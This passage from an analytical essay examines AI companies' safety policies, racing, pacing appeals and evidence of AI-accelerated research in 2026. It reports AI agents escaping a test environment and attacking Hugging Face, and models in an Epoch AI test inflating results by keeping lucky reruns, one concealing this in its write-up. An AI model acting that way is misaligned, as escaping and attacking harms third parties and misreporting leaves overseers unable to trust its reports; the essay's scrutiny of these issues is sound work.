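| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay until it does | One of those competitors lacks strong safety measures |

If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but the promise does not necessarily require a delay. Since April the policy has also made clear that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances. Anthropic would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves it free to decide either way.

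OpenAI and Anthropic place the burden of proof on opposite sides. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until it has confirmed that a rival is behaving dangerously. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that every close rival is safe. In practice, companies know little about each other's unreleased models, which keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place but leaves Anthropic with no obligation to delay. A long lag in monitoring rivals would therefore make Anthropic's promises largely irrelevant, even if every company were behaving well.

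Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives some support for tying caution to a lead. But Anthropic's obligation would end as soon as the company stopped believing its lead was significant. A single capability surprise from a rival could end the obligation overnight, even if the surprise gave no reason to think Anthropic's own model had become safer.

### Do the policies mention users or prices?

Both companies' clauses concern a rival's capability and how well the rival controls it. Neither company reserves the right to lower its safeguards because a rival has gained users or cut its prices. Neither ChatGPT's popularity nor the low cost of training DeepSeek-V3 would have triggered either clause.

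Use and cost do appear elsewhere in Anthropic's policy, but as reasons for more caution. The table of thresholds lists "capability or usage", and one row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that can access sensitive assets. A model could reach that threshold without becoming more capable, if Anthropic or a government started using it more widely. A model can meet the threshold for automated research by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than about five times the cost. One that could do the work but was too expensive might meet that test after its running costs fell.

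Falling costs could also weaken Anthropic's restraint indirectly. Its promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that every competitor close to a highly capable model is being careful. Cheaper development would bring more companies close to such a model, and the promise would no longer apply if even one of them were careless or secretive.

User numbers and prices may weaken restraint even if these texts don't show it, because a company is unlikely to publish a plan to lower its standards if a rival becomes popular. The clauses also cover only severe dangers, whereas Google responded to ChatGPT by relaxing its reviews for fairness, toxicity and accuracy. Much racing involves decisions about when to launch products whose risks fall below the thresholds in these documents.

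Qi models that kind of decision. Two companies each choose when to release a model that improves with time, and whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market. In Qi's example, a model that has been in development for time t has quality

1 − exp(−γt),

where γ is the speed of improvement and 1 is the highest possible quality. With future profits discounted at rate r, a company without competitors would release at time

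(1/γ) ln((γ + r)/r).

With γ = 1 and r = 0.1, a company without a competitor releases after 2.4 units of time, at a quality of 0.91. Competition makes both companies hurry. By Qi's formula, if the first to release gets 60% of the market, the release comes at 0.72 units and a quality of 0.51. If the first gets 75%, it comes at 0.28 units and a quality of 0.25. These numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that better quality always means less harm, which is doubtful for AI that can be used as a weapon. But they show how adoption news could lead companies to rush. A company that sees millions of people start using a rival's product and keep using it will raise its estimate of the first mover's share, and no clause in its safety policy will apply to that change.

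Qi also finds that voluntary promises to delay can hold if everyone can observe them and detect violations. Anthropic's old promise was public, but outsiders could not easily have checked whether its protections were adequate. Anthropic itself also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

### OpenAI's pause

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its then-unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyberattack skills. On 18 August, it announced that it had responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterward. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models in training, which added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

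The two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The article adds that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical threshold, so a written commitment seems to have had some effect. OpenAI also acted without waiting for Anthropic, its closest rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

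Astra's abilities were not the only cause. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to this, but its announcement listed the incident first among the developments that led to them. Several senior safety staff had also recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios more researchers would have left without a pause. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentioned less flattering theories, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to limit spending before selling shares to the public.

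The restraint was also brief. In 2025, OpenAI had said it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework eleven days after finding that Astra might have reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release. Astra reached customers two days later, less than a month after the company first suspected it was Critical.

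### The appeals for slower development

By 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the phrase on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing how fast models become more capable. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the danger.

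Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and needed government support. He also argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage.

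Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that a growing number of company leaders did so within two days. Hassabis had already proposed an industry body to test the most advanced models.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was suspicious because Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A company in that position might want everyone to slow down, because that would preserve its lead. This motive explains Altman's and Musk's support less well, since their companies were trying to catch up. But giving support didn't require either of them to delay a model.

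### Cheaper models ten days later

On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within hours of each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as its flagship, Fable 5.1, by the company's account, and cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5, released in July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two models related to Astra and intended for everyday work. It priced them 50% below a promotional rate it was already offering on GPT-5.6. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports these details and quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, as saying that the two companies were in a "price war".

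Both companies were responding to customers who had become more careful about spending and to competition from cheap open-weight models. The releases were probably not a reaction to any single surprise. They also did not start a new contest, because developing a model takes longer than ten days and OpenAI regularly follows a flagship with cheaper versions.

This competition did not visibly weaken Anthropic's safety checks. The company said Opus 5.5 had undergone its most rigorous alignment testing so far, had been evaluated by outside groups, and had the same tier of safeguards as Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks, biology and AI development. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, but they are consistent with the response to DeepSeek-R1, when OpenAI cut prices without any known reduction in testing.

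A price war could later make restraint easier or harder. Kharazian thought it would reduce what the companies earn from their models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies have less reason to race when being ahead is less profitable. But thin profits would also make it harder for a company to survive a long delay, an effect the model leaves out.

After the September appeal, companies released models both at the frontier and below it. Google gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored above Epoch AI's trend, on 9 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of that month. These dates do not suggest that the appeal slowed the release of the most capable models. The companies might have moved faster without it, but they continued to compete over price and users while their leaders discussed limits on capability.

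### Whether the releases broke a promise

None of these releases contradicted what the leaders had asked for. The employees' letter was addressed to the US government, and Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, defended OpenAI's pause on similar grounds, describing pacing as taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period. OpenAI's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, described pacing as collective action by developers combined with government intervention. The company published detailed proposals on cybersecurity and said that proposals on pacing would come soon.

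Anthropic kept the one promise it had made on its own. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had begun work inside the company. The essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

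Qi's model supports a law that sets a minimum standard systems must meet before release. In the same model, a fixed waiting period does harm, because companies that cannot improve a system during the wait will declare it finished sooner to keep their place in line. Testing requirements like Amodei's are closer to a minimum standard, provided that a system can fail the tests.

The charge of hypocrisy is therefore weak, but the defense is not very reassuring. The leaders had said the danger was serious and that they wanted to slow down together, and they kept competing because nobody had yet made the others slow down. Anthropic had reasoned the same way in February, when it gave up its promise to pause. Companies behave this way in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each will race if it expects the others to. Embedded evaluators could help by shortening the monitoring lag.

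Anthropic hopes to improve the industry's standards by example. Amodei thinks this works best when the company is in front, but he acknowledged that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks those practices are inadequate, especially since Amodei believes a company can still set an example from second place.

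## What news of self-improving AI would look like

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, his first reason was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. If that help became large at one company, its rivals would eventually find out. A self-improvement signal is evidence that a developer's AI systems are substantially speeding up the development of their successors, even if people still do part of the research or the speed-up later levels off. Evidence that a company's staff were using AI to make two years' progress in one would qualify, but evidence that AI writes most of a company's code would not, unless its models also improved faster as a result.

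### Where the signal would first appear

The earliest evidence would be inside the company building the AI, in how fast its research goes, how efficiently it trains models and how much of the work AI does. Staff can see this evidence months before customers can, but even they find it hard to interpret.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day to its software as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator, tried to work out how much more research this meant. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that the rest of their work goes no faster than before. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use for such questions, their output then grows by a factor of

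8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

If coding had taken only a third of their time, the factor would be 2. METR's own models all gave more than 2, but on the assumption that each line of code is as good and as concise as before.

In another July note, METR (2026) warned that code is difficult to translate into research productivity. Staff surveys don't settle how much AI raises productivity either. Self-reported gains were about 4-fold in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview and about 2-fold in a METR study, and both advised a great deal of caution. Of 18 people whom Anthropic surveyed, four thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier survey of this kind, partly because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

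The share of research that AI does is an intuitive measure, but it can mislead us about how much AI speeds research up. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading research there by mid-2027. That doesn't tell us how fast the research would then go, because the remaining human tasks could limit its pace.

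### Comparison with ChatGPT and R1

| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-R1 | Self-improvement signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or private | Public from the first day | Public, including the weights | Private, perhaps for months |
| Level or rate of progress | A level of use | A level of cost | A rate of progress |
| Who can verify it | Anyone can try the product, but only OpenAI knows the user count | Anyone can test the model, but the training cost is harder to check | The developer and any evaluators it lets in |
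| How fast rivals can copy it | About four months for Google's Bard | At once for the weights | Unknown, since rivals get neither the model nor the methods |
| Whether it carries a warning | Very little | Some, about misuse of open weights | Yes, about losing control of AI development |

The second row matters most for racing. A rival that learns of another company's capability level knows roughly how far behind it is and can plan to catch up, but if it learns of a faster rate of progress, it knows the gap will keep growing. Suppose two companies have the same score on Epoch AI's capability index, and one keeps gaining the usual 14 points a year while the other gains 28. After a year the slower company is 14 points behind, and it would need another year to catch up even if its rival stopped.

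### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, was the nearest thing to a real signal of self-improvement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

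METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the truth were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

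Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, in which case the doubling is partly an error, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A faster pace is a sign of self-improvement only if AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR called its estimate substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a larger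 part in late 2025.

METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable precaution against racing, but it also leaves rivals with an alarming conclusion and little of the evidence they would need to judge it.

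Without the unreleased models, the published benchmark data would not have persuaded a skeptic that progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear once the internal models are included. A competitor that carefully tested every public Claude model might therefore have missed it.

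### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In late October or early November, the company told prospective investors in a draft prospectus that it "may imminently meet" it. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models.

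In a report published the day before, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Relying on a forecast is sensible if the aim is to prepare before the danger arrives, but rivals can verify a forecast even less easily than a test result. It is also unclear what Anthropic now has to do. The two promises in its policy that could delay a model apply to models that reach roughly this level, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not. The announcement therefore mainly indicated that these obligations were approaching.

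### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Twelve days later, OpenAI published a different kind of internal evidence, pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity, where lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledges that publishing it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared standards more urgent.

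overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The right-hand column below converts them into the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and counts by token, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
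| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The differences in loss look small, but by the usual scaling laws each further reduction takes a larger increase in computing power than the last, so progress at a steady rate of investment should slow down. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that progress sped up. They fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

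The impressive break in the trend has several possible explanations. OpenAI could have trained larger models, collected better data or found better methods, and either people or AI could have found those methods. Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training might conceivably come as soon as 2027, as one already had in mathematics. That puts AI's largest effect on pre-training in the future, so people may have contributed more than AI to the acceleration of 2026.

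The way OpenAI measured its models could partly explain the graph's shape. It tested them on a small set of code from its own software, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape was an artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the earlier part of the graph but would not by itself produce a break in 2026.

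Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes models better. OpenAI's figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reasoning models transformed what AI could do. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that when their loss stays the same, open models gain capability about half as fast as the best open models overall. An observer who tracked only loss would have missed the rise of reasoning models, and could miss a company whose AI was mainly improving the later stages of training.

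### AI working alone

If AI has doubled the pace of research at a leading company, one might expect it to make a modest discovery unaided. In October, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported on an Epoch AI test of this. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and asked for a new way to improve a model after pre-training. They compared the results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing it.

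Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models then exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest ones, although they had acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still failed to match it, so models seem to have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

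Epoch AI's result is consistent with METR's. An AI that can't run a project can still save a good researcher hours of coding every day, and METR measured people and AI working together, with newer models than Epoch AI tested. METR had made a similar point in May, when it criticized Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it completely. Epoch AI's result is better evidence against the idea that research at these companies can already run without people. However, one method is a small sample, and Owen and Bye expect recent models to be far ahead of those from a year earlier.

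AI agents that exaggerate in their write-ups may also exaggerate when a company asks how much they have accelerated its research, and its managers could believe them. Rivals could then hear a false claim of self-improving AI from executives who sincerely believe it.

### What else could look the same

Rivals will usually have less evidence than METR had. They are most likely to see a model that costs less than expected for its ability, with no explanation. DeepSeek's R1 looked like this to many people in January 2025, but DeepSeek had published its methods, so specialists could trace the source of the savings. A company with a self-improving AI would have strong reasons to keep its methods secret.

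Suppose the cost of a fixed level of AI ability normally falls 4-fold in a year, as Amodei estimated, and one company's price falls 8-fold. The extra factor of 2 could come from AI finding better training methods, but it could also come from chips that are twice as efficient, better training data, or a decision to halve the price and accept lower profits.

A jump in capability could also come from copying, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. The company gets much of the benefit of the rival's research without having to repeat it. Copying mostly helps companies that are behind, because the leader has nobody to copy. An unexplained jump by a company in fifth place is therefore weaker evidence of self-improvement than the same jump by the leader.

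Self-improving AI should produce gains that keep coming, at shorter intervals, without a matching increase in staff or computing power. A better dataset, by contrast, tends to produce one improvement and then no more. New chips leave traces in purchases and deliveries, and competitors can usually buy them too. But an observer needs several releases to recognize the pattern of self-improvement, and the company may be well ahead by the third.

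Noise in the scores makes the wait longer. Epoch AI's data give Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is nearly 7 points wide. A company that doubled its pace from 14 to 28 points a year would need about six months to get 7 points above its old trend.

### A false alarm

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without AI improving itself. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October of that year. In a separate analysis of four measures of capability, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models, which people developed, appear to have caused the acceleration in both analyses.

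A 90% acceleration is a factor of 1.9, the same as METR's main estimate for Anthropic in 2026. Suppose two companies had agreed in 2024 to pace their AI development, and each had promised to race if the other's AI began to speed up its own development. One company introduces reasoning models, and its scores start to climb almost twice as fast. Its rival can see the faster climb but not the cause, so it decides that the agreement is over and orders its staff to go at full speed. The first company sees this and does the same, which leaves both in a race that neither wanted, even though each kept its promise.

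This mistake would have been fairly easy to correct. OpenAI sold its first reasoning model in September 2024, so rivals could see what was new about it, and DeepSeek reproduced the approach within months. If a company had kept its reasoning model for internal use, rivals would have found it much harder to work out what was behind its progress. An evaluator with access to the research could have told them that people had developed the method, without revealing how it worked.

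### A missed alarm

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than 2-fold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

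No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet that difference determines whether the threshold has been crossed. Readers of the public report would have concluded that it had not been, but readers of the private report would have put the odds at about even.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, at least 113 days passed before METR published its review on 5 November. In 113 days, a company progressing at twice the usual 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index would gain about 4.3 points more than usual, nearly as much as the 5 points by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record.

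This happened at a company that had invited evaluators in and let them publish their disagreement. A secretive developer could have hidden the same news for longer. The delay did no known harm, since METR considered the models themselves safe enough, but a warning that comes sixteen weeks late is much less useful if progress is speeding up.

### A faster cheat

Self-improvement would make any monitoring lag more harmful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that breaks a pacing agreement builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, where g is the speed of safety work and L is the lag. The model caps speed at 1, but the following illustration extends it to a firm whose AI lets it develop at speed 2.

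| Speed of the cheating firm | Formula with g = 0.5 | Lead when L = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − 0.5) × L | 0.1 |
| 2 | (2 − 0.5) × L | 0.3 |

Doubling the firm's speed triples its lead, because the lead depends on how much faster the firm goes than the agreed pace. To keep the lead at 0.1, monitors would have to cut the lag to a third, for example by reporting every month instead of every three months.

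Better monitoring might not be enough to prevent a race. In the original example, pacing is worth more to the firms than racing if the hazard exceeds 0.5. If both firms could reach speed 2 while safety still advanced at 0.5, that threshold would rise to 1.5, or to 1.0 if AI also doubled the speed of safety work. The example's hazard of 0.7 is below both thresholds, so the firms would race even with perfect monitoring. Self-improving AI would probably increase the hazard too, perhaps by enough to make pacing worthwhile again, but nobody knows by how much.

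### Reactions in November

METR's finding reached a wide audience the same day through an Associated Press story, which appeared as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). It also surprised specialists. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had publicly estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier in its report on Opus 5.5, though few people had changed their expectations in response.

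The clearest response from a rival was OpenAI's release of its loss data, 17 days after METR's report. Altman called it the most important thing the company had published in a while and hoped the field could agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR urged other companies to publish the same measure, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic had. For at least a few weeks, the two companies were competing partly over openness. But a company gives up much less by disclosing data than by delaying a model, and neither company is known to have postponed a model because of what the other revealed. Any speeding up by a rival in response would not be visible yet either, since a new training run takes months to produce a model.

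Investors had little chance to trade on the news about Anthropic, because the company was still preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, as the company's core business plan. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this, and that it would do no more to limit the pace of development than admit evaluators unless the whole industry did. Investors who read the prospectus therefore had reason to take the evidence that alarmed METR's readers as good news, because it suggested that the plan was working. If that evidence helps Anthropic raise money, the money could fund further acceleration, as ChatGPT's popularity helped to justify spending on new models.

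Governments may not even have seen the evidence. Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested. OpenAI's data was easier for officials to use. Altman noted that AI companies had already agreed with the White House to develop safety standards, and proposed discussing perplexity as part of that work. If Ivanov's estimate for open models also held for closed ones, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, because companies would keep improving their models by other means.
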